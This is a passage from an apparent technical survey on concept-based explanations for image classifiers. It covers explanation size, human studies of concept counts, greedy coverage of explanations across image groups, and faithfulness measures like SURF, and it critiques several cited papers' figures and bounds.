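| LF-CBM | 58.1 / 71.1 | 61.4 / 67.6 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 56.1 | 60.2 / 70.0 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2 / 49.0 | 35.4 / 54.6 | 46.7 / 57.2 |

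M-CBM loses a modest 3 to 7 points at five concepts. The corrected VLG-CBM reaches 69.1% on CUB, almost the same as the 68.9% that Srivastava and colleagues measured for random concepts with a classifier of nearly identical accuracy. The two tests count concepts slightly differently, but the corrected model's accuracy seems to depend little on what its concepts mean.

M-CBM also has this problem. It is more accurate than a version of itself that uses random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two are about equally accurate at 10 or more. Its results also depend on the model that names and labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, the names became more generic, more concepts merged, and the ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 to 1,768 concepts. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

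The figures for DN-CBM are hard to reconcile with what Rao and colleagues reported. They plotted accuracy against the number of concepts needed to reach 90% of the class score, for many combinations of autoencoder and head. They found the expected trade-off, but concluded that a small loss of accuracy is enough to get "very few concepts per decision". With no size limit, DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet was 72.9% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 79.5% with ViT-B/16. At an NCC of 5, it fell by 26 and 19 points. Part of the difference is probably due to the stricter counting rule, which includes evidence against a class and averages over classes that the model rejected.

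Rao and colleagues also describe a case where a shorter explanation improved accuracy. They trained DN-CBM to distinguish land birds from water birds on photographs that showed every land bird against land and every water bird against water, and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for water birds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", so the model was clearly relying on backgrounds. On test images with mixed backgrounds, accuracy was 82.8%. Removing the five of the ten concepts that did not describe birds raised it to 89.4%. A person can make this correction with ten concepts but would struggle with the full vocabulary of 8,192.

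The number of concepts in an explanation also doesn't show how informative each one is. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's main concept was "black mask across eyes". The corrected VLG-CBM gave a list of about the same length, but its top four items were all absent concepts, including "NOT large black spider". In LF-CBM's explanations for CUB, absent concepts made up 23% of the top five.

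### How many concepts people can use

An NEC of 5 is a guess about how many concepts readers will tolerate. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, with 125 participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. At the time, well-known concept methods used vocabularies of 112, 660 and 1,197 concepts.

Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present in each photograph. The interface used these marks to compute a score for each of four possible classes, and participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

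| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' marks gave the highest score to the class the model predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks would have given the right class, so every error comes from participants misjudging which concepts were present. With four classes, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

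With longer lists, people took more time overall and were less reliable at spotting concepts. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8 and 1.4 seconds when there were 32, so haste may explain some of the drop in reliability. Accuracy in identifying the class barely changed, seemingly because the extra concepts made up for the extra mistakes. Even 8 concepts were hardly better than example images, which took less time.

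In the second part of the study, participants chose whether they preferred explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. They saw how often each length matched the model's predictions, and longer explanations matched more often. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice, with 33%, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. Some participants wanted the most correct explanation regardless of length. Others stopped at 16 because the improvement beyond that was small.

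From these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper bound of 32 concepts, but the evidence for that particular number is thin. Recognition fell steadily between 8 and 32 concepts, with no sudden drop, and the first part of the study did not test longer explanations. The bound is therefore based mostly on the 6% of participants who chose 64. Participants also had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone reading hundreds of concepts for every image, and the study gives good reason to think that shortening explanations helps even when they are already well below 32 concepts.

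In a later study, Srivastava and colleagues showed crowdworkers the top five concepts from VLG-CBM next to the top five from another model and asked which list was more reasonable. On a scale where 3 means no difference and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM, the average was 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, from 600 ratings each. People slightly preferred VLG-CBM's lists, but every list had five concepts, so the results don't show whether five is a good number. A slider like the one Panigrahi and colleagues tested avoids the need for a single limit, but if the model relies on many concepts, a shortened list leaves some of them out, as LaBo's top five does.

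### Several smallest sets

Several explanations may tie for the smallest possible size. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) constructed a dataset to show this in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*. It has six clusters of 200 points each, at the corners of a hexagon, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A concept is defined by a straight line between clusters and is present for the points on one side. There are 15 such concepts. A model needs at least three of them to classify the points, and Brown and colleagues count seven combinations of three that work.

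Seven may be one too many. They also state that any given concept can be completed to a working set in two ways. If every concept in use belongs to two sets of three, the total number of places in the sets must be even, but seven sets have 21 places. We can count the sets by hand. Three lines are necessary only if the classes alternate around the hexagon, and a linear head then works with six combinations:

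- Two sets cut off three corners of the same class, one corner per line.
- Three sets split the hexagon in half and cut off the middle corner of each half.
- One set consists of the three lines that split the hexagon in half.

All the explanations, whether there are six or seven, have three concepts and classify every cluster correctly. Size and accuracy therefore give no reason to prefer one over another, although a person would describe them very differently.

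An ordinary training run returns only one of these sets. Brown and colleagues instead sample 1,000 models, discard the inaccurate ones and select 20 sets that differ as much as possible, so that an expert can choose the most meaningful one. The result depends heavily on how they measure the difference. Two versions of the procedure found six working sets, one found five, and the other three found only one.

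Letting an expert choose among equally small sets of concepts is harmless for a bottleneck model, because the model then uses the chosen concepts. In post-hoc extraction, an expert who picks the most familiar set may pick one that the classifier does not use.

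## How much of the data a few explanations cover

The searches of Canizales and colleagues often return hundreds or thousands of equally good explanations for a single image, too many to choose among easily. To describe how a classifier treats a group of images, someone has to pick a few explanations that many of the images share.

### From one image to a group

Canizales and colleagues first run the search on every image in a group, such as all the correctly classified cars, and count how many images have each explanation. Two images share an explanation only if both the concepts and their signs match, so "road" with a plus and "road" with a minus are different explanations.

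Let $B$ be the group and $B_E$ the set of images in it that have explanation $E$. The coverage of one explanation, and the best coverage obtainable with $K$ of them, are

$$\mathrm{cov}(E) = \frac{|B_E|}{|B|}, \qquad \mathrm{MaxCov@}K = \max_{|S| = K}\; \frac{\big|\bigcup_{E \in S} B_E\big|}{|B|}.$$

The union counts an image once, however many of the chosen explanations apply to it. Two explanations that cover 60% each may together cover from 60% to 100%, so the $K$ explanations with the highest individual coverage are not necessarily the $K$ that cover the most images together. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose 5 explanations out of 5,000. Finding the best $K$ is called the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

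### Choosing greedily

Canizales and colleagues use a greedy method instead. It picks the explanation that covers the most images, then the one that adds the most new images, and so on until it has $K$. Suppose there are ten images and three explanations:

- A covers images 1 to 6.
- B covers images 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8.
- C covers images 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

With $K = 2$, the greedy method first picks A, which covers the most images on its own, six. B and C would each add two more, so the method covers eight of the ten images whichever it picks next. B and C together cover all ten, but the greedy method misses this pair because it starts with A. It needs all three explanations to cover all ten images.

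There is a limit to how badly this can go. Suppose the best $K$ explanations cover $M$ images and the greedy method has covered $G$ so far. The best $K$ include at least $M - G$ images that it has not reached, so at least one of them would add $(M - G)/K$ or more. The greedy method picks something at least as good, which means that each step cuts the shortfall to at most $1 - 1/K$ of what it was. After $K$ steps,

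$$\text{images covered} \;\ge\; \Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^{K}\Big] M \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) M \approx 0.632\,M.$$

For $K = 2$ the guarantee is 75%, or 7.5 of the ten images, so the worst possible result is 8. The guarantee is 67% for $K = 5$ and 65% for $K = 10$.

According to *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019), Uriel Feige showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage in general, assuming P ≠ NP. Results on real data are usually much better. *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (2026) cites earlier work in which the greedy method always reached at least 95% of the best coverage on such data for $K \ge 50$, although an analyst would rarely want to read 50 explanations.

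The greedy method cannot exceed the maximum coverage, so the figures Canizales and colleagues report are lower bounds on the maximum they define. If the method reaches 100% coverage with ten explanations, ten are enough, and fewer might be.

### Comparing two parts of a group

To test whether explanations generalise, Canizales and colleagues randomly split a group of images into two parts and list the $K$ most frequent explanations in each. Their score is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. With $K = 5$, four shared explanations give a score of 4/6, or 67%, and three give 3/7, or 43%.

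For values of $K$ from 1 to 5, the top explanations stayed stable in most cases, for both correct and incorrect classifications, though some scores were zero. Longer explanations overlapped less, because two sets that differ by a single concept count as different. LEACE erasure combined with NaiveEnum, which searches only sets of one or two concepts, scored consistently high.

Such overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, as Canizales and colleagues argue, because there are thousands of possible explanations. It shows that the ranking is not an accident of the sample, but it is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Both parts come from the same group and the same classifier, so an explanation that applies to most of one part will almost certainly apply to most of the other, even if its concept makes no sense. With VGG19, for instance, the word "modest" is an abductive explanation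 for 96% of the annual crop images.

The score can also be too low. For ResNet18's cars, "flight" with a minus covers 88% of the images and "taxi" with a plus covers 86%. If one ranks first in one part and the other ranks first in the other part, the score at $K = 1$ is zero, even though each explanation covers nearly nine in ten images in both parts. It would be more informative to choose $K$ explanations on one part and measure how many images they cover in the other.

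### Full coverage with five or ten explanations

In each of the four groups that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure procedure. The next best procedure needed no more than ten. No procedure was best for every group, and their results differed widely. The table gives the highest coverage listed for any single explanation. A dash means the researchers did not use that procedure. They list no abductive explanations from LEACE for these groups.

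| Images | Abductive, Ortho | Abductive, SpLiCE | Contrastive, Ortho | Contrastive, SpLiCE | Contrastive, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 88% | 17% | 19% | 47% | 89% |
| ResNet18, misclassified trucks | 63% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| CLIP, deer | 74% | 6% | 24% | 41% | 58% |
| CLIP, frogs | 94% | 2% | 10% | 99% | 78% |
| VGG19, cats | 57% | – | 16% | – | 35% |

For the same classifier and the same frog images, one abductive explanation ("reptile") covers 94% of the images when the erasure procedure is Ortho, while the most common one covers 2% when it is SpLiCE. Coverage therefore reflects the erasure procedure at least as much as the classifier.

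The result for the cats is hard to reconcile with the claim about five explanations. With Ortho, the four most widespread abductive explanations cover 57%, 11%, 9% and 9%. A fifth can cover at most 9%, so five would cover at most 95% even if none overlapped. With LEACE, the top four contrastive explanations cover 35%, 15%, 15% and 15%, so five would again cover at most 95%. Either the published list leaves out some widespread explanations, or this group needs more than five.

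Full coverage is also easier to reach in small groups. For the deer that VGG19 misclassifies as cars, every listed coverage is a multiple of 20%, which suggests the group has only five images. Five explanations can always cover five images if each image has at least one explanation. For the horses that CLIP misclassifies as cars, every listed coverage is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests a group of nine.

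All these figures exclude images that did not meet the inclusion requirements. Canizales and colleagues also found that a few explanations each cover many images, while a long tail of others each apply to only a few. They conclude that only the small set of explanations covering the most images needs human attention. This is reasonable for learning what is typical of a group, but unusual faults might appear in the tail, which the researchers describe as containing corner cases.

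Much of the sharp drop in individual coverage on merged groups is simple arithmetic, though the researchers take it as a sign that the explanations are characteristic of each group. An explanation that covers 88% of one group and none of three others of the same size covers 22% of the mixture. The other groups are unlikely to add much coverage, because an abductive explanation has to preserve each image's own predicted class.

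### Why small sets cover more images

Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than those with three or more. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large explanations is unnecessary. It is less clear how much of this pattern comes from the classifiers, because the definitions and search limits both favour small sets.

Subset-minimality limits how many images a larger set can cover, because a set counts as an explanation for an image only if no smaller part of it is sufficient. If "taxi" alone is an explanation for 86% of the cars, the larger sets that contain "taxi" can be explanations only for the other 14%. Without subset-minimality, a larger set would cover at least as many images as any set inside it, because under monotonicity, adding a concept to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

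There are also more large sets than small ones. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 300 single concepts, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. The signs have to match too, and three concepts allow eight combinations of plus and minus, compared with two for one concept. Two images that each need three concepts are therefore much less likely to have exactly the same explanation than two images that each need one.

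The searches add to the imbalance because NaiveEnum looks for every explanation of one or two concepts on every image, but no algorithm does the same for sets of three or more. XpEnum finds these larger sets only if they turn up within its 250 rounds. XpSatEnum tries each explanation on the other images, but if a subset also works on a new image, it records the subset instead. The count of images that a set covers is therefore nearly complete for small sets but often too low for large ones.

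Some of the result is still a real finding, because the definitions don't require a single concept to be sufficient for 86% of the cars. Large sets of concepts can also, in principle, cover nearly everything. For the lakes that VGG19 misclassifies as pasture, the most widespread abductive explanation with Ortho combines "fog", "smoke", "comet" and "duck", and covers 96% of the images.

That example also contains an error. "Fog" and "smoke" alone are listed with 56%. An image cannot have both sets as minimal explanations, so the two figures should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 152%. The researchers pooled the results of the three search algorithms, and XpEnum can return sets that are not minimal when monotonicity fails, which probably explains the overlap. The same error appears in the crops that CLIP classifies as a highway, where the contrastive explanation "solar" and "court"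 covers 92% and "solar" alone covers 51%. Removing the non-minimal sets would lower the coverage of large explanations and so increase the advantage of small ones.

The advice to skip large sets goes too far. A search limited to two concepts would have missed the most widespread abductive explanation for ResNet18's cars with SpLiCE, which has four concepts, and the most widespread contrastive one with Ortho, which has six. When the researchers weighted explanations by coverage, sets of eight concepts or fewer made up most of the total in the four main groups, so eight is a more realistic search limit than two.

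### Blurring everything except a few objects

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) build summaries without examining the network's internals. Their concepts are objects or parts of objects, such as "bed" or "wall", that people have outlined in the images. They suggest that a segmentation model could draw the outlines automatically.

To test a set of objects $S$, they blur every pixel outside those objects and run the classifier on the result, $x_S$. They also soften the edges between the sharp and blurred areas, because a crisp outline could give away what an object is. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $y$ on the original image, the set is sufficient when

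$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x).$$

The condition depends only on the score for one class. Suppose an image scores 10 for "bedroom" and 9.8 for "living room", and after blurring the scores are 9.6 and 9.9. The set passes, although the classifier now predicts "living room". If the scores are the raw outputs of the last layer, as the algorithm's reference to a "logit" suggests, the threshold also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to every class score would change no prediction, but a "bedroom" score could then fall from 110 to 104.5 and still pass, which is equivalent to a fall from 10 to 4.5 on the original scale.

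Vasu and colleagues look for all the subset-minimal sufficient sets of an image, which they call its complete explanation. Like Canizales and colleagues, they assume that adding evidence does not lower the score. Their algorithm is a beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage:

1. Start with an image in which every object is blurred.
2. Extend each candidate set by one object, and run the classifier on each new set.
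3. Store the sets that reach 95% of the original score.
4. Of the sets that do not, keep the three with the highest scores and return to step 2.
5. When no candidates remain, delete every stored set that contains a smaller stored set.

With three candidates and at most five extensions each, the search tests no more than 15 sets per stage once it is under way. This is fast, but it can miss explanations. It can also return sets that are not minimal, despite a theorem that rules this out, if step 5 compares only stored sets, as in the description of the algorithm. For example, the search might reach "wall, bed and lamp" through "wall and bed" without testing "bed and lamp". If "bed and lamp" is sufficient, the larger set is not minimal, but the search could still return it because "bed and lamp" was never stored.

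The number of objects per explanation was roughly bell-shaped around three.

### Covering a whole class

To summarise a class, Vasu and colleagues collect the explanations of all the images that the classifier assigns to it. The greedy method then adds one explanation at a time until every image has at least one on the list. They call the result a covering explanation and each entry a clause. For "bedroom", the clauses that cover at least 3% of the images are:

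| Clause | Share of bedrooms |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

"Bed" does not make "wall and bed" redundant, because in a quarter of the images the bed alone was not enough. The list therefore cannot be read as an ordinary logical formula. Every clause contains either "bed" or "wall", so the formula would reduce to "bed or wall", which is true of almost any indoor photograph. According to the paper's abstract, satisfying a formula guarantees a high score for the class, but a visible wall does not guarantee one. Finding out whether a clause applies to a new image requires repeating the blurring test on that image.

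Here the greedy method solves *set cover*, which requires covering every image with as few explanations as possible. Maximum coverage instead fixes the number of explanations and aims to cover as many images as possible. Vasu and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a list of explanations within a factor of $(1 - 1/e)\ln N$ of the shortest, where $N$ is the number of images.

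This bound is true but weaker than the standard one. The paper they cite for it, Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, gives a threshold of $(1 - o(1))\ln n$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $n$ grows. Feige's proof assumes that NP has no slightly superpolynomial algorithms, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) removed the need for this stronger assumption by proving that approximating set cover within $(1 - \varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces the steps that led to this result.

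The factor $1 - 1/e$ was probably taken by mistake from maximum coverage, where it is the correct threshold, as *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* confirms. With 700 images, $(1 - 1/e)\ln N$ is about 4.1 and $\ln N$ is about 6.6, so the mistake makes the problem look easier than it is in the worst case, but it does not affect the algorithm.

Vasu and colleagues also state that if the shortest list has $m^*$ clauses, the greedy list has at most $m^* \ln N$. A page of notes on algorithms, algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, gives the usual guarantee:

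$$\text{clauses used} \le m^* H(d), \qquad H(d) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d} \approx 0.58 + \ln d,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of images that one explanation covers. The version with $\ln N$ fails for tiny classes. If two images share one explanation, it would allow only 0.69 clauses. In the example with A, B and C, $d$ is 6 and the shortest list has two explanations, so the usual guarantee allows at most four. The greedy method uses three.

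### Clauses that fit several classes

A covering explanation is built for one class at a time, so it can include clauses that fit other classes equally well. "Wall", for example, can help cover bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Such a clause raises coverage in each class but does little to explain why the classifier chose one class over another. Cooper and Amgoud's definition rules this out by requiring an explanation to guarantee the classifier's answer in every case it covers.

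Vasu and colleagues build one ordered list for all classes. Each entry pairs a set of objects with a class, and the first entry that matches an image determines its class. At every step, the algorithm counts the remaining images that each set explains, grouped by predicted class. It assigns the set the most common of those classes and counts the explained images with other predicted classes as errors. It then adds the set with the fewest errors to the list, breaking ties in favor of the set that explains the most images, and removes the images that set explains. A final entry assigns the most common class overall to any images left.

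Suppose there are ten bedrooms and ten kitchens, and three objects are each sufficient on their own in some of them:

| Object | Bedrooms explained | Kitchens explained |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 to 8 | None |
| Stove | None | 1 to 7 |
| Wall | 7 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

The covering explanations, "bed or wall" for bedrooms and "stove or wall" for kitchens, both have full coverage. For the ordered list, "bed" and "stove" have no errors, while "wall" would have four, since it explains five kitchens and four bedrooms. The algorithm therefore adds "bed" for bedrooms, then "stove" for kitchens. Of the remaining images, "wall" explains two bedrooms and three kitchens, so the algorithm adds it last, paired with "kitchen". The list classifies 18 of the 20 images correctly. With "wall" first, it would have classified only 16 correctly.

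Broad clauses therefore end up near the bottom, after more specific clauses have removed most of the images the broad ones would get wrong. Readers have to keep the order in mind, because "wall" now means "a wall explains the image, and neither a bed nor a stove does".

Vasu and colleagues prove that if some ordered list of these sets classifies every image correctly, their algorithm will find one that does. They guarantee only that the list has no more clauses than there are images or distinct explanations, whichever is smaller. Choosing the sets with the fewest errors first can make the list long, because a set that explains one image without error goes ahead of one that explains 500 images with one error.

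### How well the summaries match the classifier

The researchers tested a convolutional network, VGG-19, and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on two image datasets. They used the ten largest scene categories of ADE20K, where the concepts are objects in the scene, and all of Pascal-Parts, where the concepts are parts of objects. They built the summaries on one set of images and evaluated them on a separate validation set.

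"Fidelity+" is the share of the original score that remains after removing every object that appears in an explanation, so lower is better. "Fidelity−" is the share that remains after keeping only the objects in one explanation, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Classifier | Ordered list matches classifier | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.113 | 0.992 |
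| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 0.314 | 1.029 |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.219 | 0.961 |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.339 | 0.955 |

High values of Fidelity− are expected, because the search only accepts sets that keep at least 95% of the score on the image where it finds them. Values can exceed 1 when blurring removes an object that counted against the class. Fidelity+ is a better test, and the transformer does worse on it, keeping about a third of its score without any of the objects in its explanations. Vasu and colleagues suggest that its richer representations use evidence that the explanations only partly capture, and that finding more explanations might recover the rest. The narrow beam may well have missed some explanations. The results also vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.378 around the transformer's average of 0.314 on ADE20K.

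By design, covering explanations cover every image they were built on. On validation images, coverage levelled off at about 85% with 20 clauses for the two classes shown, "street" and "bedroom", so about 15% of the coverage did not carry over to new images. Canizales and colleagues report full coverage, but on the same images that supplied the explanations, so their figure is not comparable with the 85%. Twenty clauses of about three objects each come to about 60 entries for one class, although many objects are repeated: the six bedroom clauses use only five different labels.

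Vasu and colleagues also write that the ordered list explains about 85% of the transformer's behaviour on ADE20K. They seem to get this figure by dividing 75.7%, which they define as the share of images on which the list matches the classifier's decision, by the classifier's accuracy of about 90%. But the 75.7% already measures how much of the behaviour the list reproduces, so dividing it by the accuracy only inflates it. On Pascal-Parts, the lists do not match the classifiers' decisions on almost half of the images.

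## Whether compact concept sets reflect the classifier's own computation

A list of concepts that disagrees with its classifier on almost half of the images describes the classifier poorly. Even a list that agreed on every image could be wrong about how the classifier works, because two procedures can reach the same answers in different ways.

A concept may seem sufficient for a classifier's label even if the classifier doesn't use it. For example, "water" may seem sufficient for nearly every image that a classifier labels "ship". If researchers tested this by training a second network on the concept scores, that network may have predicted the class from other information in the scores. If they instead erased all the other concepts, they ran the classifier's head on embeddings unlike any in its training data, and its outputs there may reveal little about how it classifies real photographs.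 The direction labelled "water" may also respond to something else, such as a flat horizon.

### A surrogate simple enough for a reader

Researchers can test faithfulness with a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts alone. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, treat the surrogate as a stand-in for the calculation a reader does mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is complicated, a short list of concepts does not make the prediction easy to understand.

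Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept's strength by the importance that the method assigns to it and adds up the results. For class $i$ with $K$ concepts, the surrogate's score is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k},$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. SURF then compares the surrogate with the classifier on all $C$ classes and $N$ images:

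$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's score for the class and $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores. The probability error lies between 0 and 1 and depends mostly on the predicted class. The score error gives every class equal weight, so it can hide a mistake about the predicted class. Kumar and Ahuja therefore report both.

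They avoid deletion tests like that of Bhusal and colleagues, which remove the most important concepts first. As with erasure, setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. The edited embedding may also be one that no real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on such embeddings. They cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature from the explanations by changing the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

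This objection is weaker for a linear head, which computes the same weighted sum for every embedding and so can't become erratic. Most of the erasure tests by Canizales and colleagues use linear heads. Their results are still hard to interpret, because the head learned to separate classes in embeddings that contain all their usual concepts. Once nearly all of those concepts are erased, the predicted class may depend on small differences that would never decide the class of a real photograph.

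### Random explanations as a check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to classify Caltech-101 photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation gives each class one concept, which points in the direction of the classification head's weight vector for that class. The concept's importance is the length of that vector. Multiplying the concept's strength in an image by its importance then gives the head's score for the class, apart from a constant that they add back. The next explanation keeps these concepts but has random importances, and the last has random concepts too.

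They compared SURF with two older measures. ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and runs the head on the result. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another post-hoc method, trains a small neural network to rebuild the embedding. Each cell gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the classifier chose the same class, followed by the probability error.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
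|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% / 0.865 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.6% / 0.125 |
| ICE's | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 | 3.3% / 0.882 |
| SURF | 100% / 0 | 97.5% / 0.862 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure rated the random concepts far above the perfect ones. Its surrogate has about a million trainable parameters, evidently enough to recover the class from random scores. The perfect concepts probably scored badly because training failed to find an exact solution that should exist. The network only has to multiply each score by one fixed vector whose dot product with every class's weight vector equals that weight vector's length. Such a vector should exist because it has 2,048 numbers and has to satisfy only 101 equations, one per class.

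ConceptSHAP's surrogate fails to score random concepts as less faithful, as the paper's abstract says earlier surrogates do. But ICE's surrogate gave the random concepts a very poor score. ICE's measure fails only when the importances are random, because it ignores them. SURF's result for the perfect explanation follows from SURF's design, since that explanation is the head written in SURF's form.

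In the last row, the surrogate picked the right class 97.5% of the time even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong, so relying on agreement over the top class can be misleading.

### Seven methods ranked

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven post-hoc methods, with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, they included CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, and a sparse autoencoder with 505 concepts, five of them active at a time. They also included MCD, which represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' refinement of MCD. The first four numeric columns are for the ResNet-50, and the last two give the probability error for VGG11 and InceptionV3.

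| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 | – | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
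| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.936 | 0.847 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On the same ResNet-50, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all did slightly worse than random concepts with random importances, which had a score error of 3.17.

Part of this is due to scale, however. Suppose the classifier gives one class a probability of 90% and each of the other 100 classes 0.1%. A surrogate can rank every class correctly and still have a probability error of 0.89 if its scores are so close together that all the probabilities are nearly equal. CRAFT's error of 0.878 looks like such a case, since its surrogate picked the right class for nine images in ten. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices and were not designed as weights in a sum.

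The same mismatch probably explains CRAFT's 19.6% attribute accuracy on a network that detects 40 attributes in celebrity faces, where a coin toss would score 50%. CRAFT's concept strengths and Sobol indices are never negative, so the surrogate's sum can't be negative either. Because a positive score means that the attribute is present, the surrogate would predict that nearly every attribute is present and be wrong about most faces.

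For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja set each concept's importance to the dot product of the class's weight vector and the concept's direction, which is exactly the weight a linear surrogate needs. They also removed these methods' leftover component because nobody can interpret it. The ranking therefore compares the published explanations, including their importances, not just the concepts. CRAFT's concepts might do considerably better with better weights.

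The rank correlation, which compares the order of all 101 classes, does not depend on the overall scale. Even the sparse autoencoder reached only 0.366. But the classifier was trained with label smoothing, which encourages it to give all the wrong classes similar scores, so much of their order may be noise that a good explanation need not reproduce.

Kumar and Ahuja offer a more basic reason for the errors. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF also applies those concepts to images of the other 100 classes. Concepts learned from rabbits therefore have to produce a low "rabbit" score for a photograph of a train. This is a fair test if an explanation is supposed to show why the classifier answered "rabbit" and not something else, but it is less fair to a method that only describes what the classifier's rabbit images have in common.

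The sparse autoencoder's lead also depends on the task. For VGG11, it had by far the smallest score error (0.47), but its surrogate matched the classifier's class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. On the face attributes, MCD was more accurate than the autoencoder (96.6% against 81.9%). For a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

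Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as concepts were added, before levelling off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts where the improvement levels off. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure, and the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD more faithful in a deletion test.

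### Concepts with the wrong names

SURF does not check whether a concept's name is right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a hybrid of the two kinds of extraction. A post-hoc bottleneck keeps a trained encoder unchanged, adds a layer that turns embeddings into concept scores, and trains a new head on the scores. In this paper, the concept layer is faithful if its scores match the concepts present in the images. This differs from faithfulness to the classifier's computation. The new head uses the score named "striped" even if that score responds to something else, and the reader then gets a false explanation.

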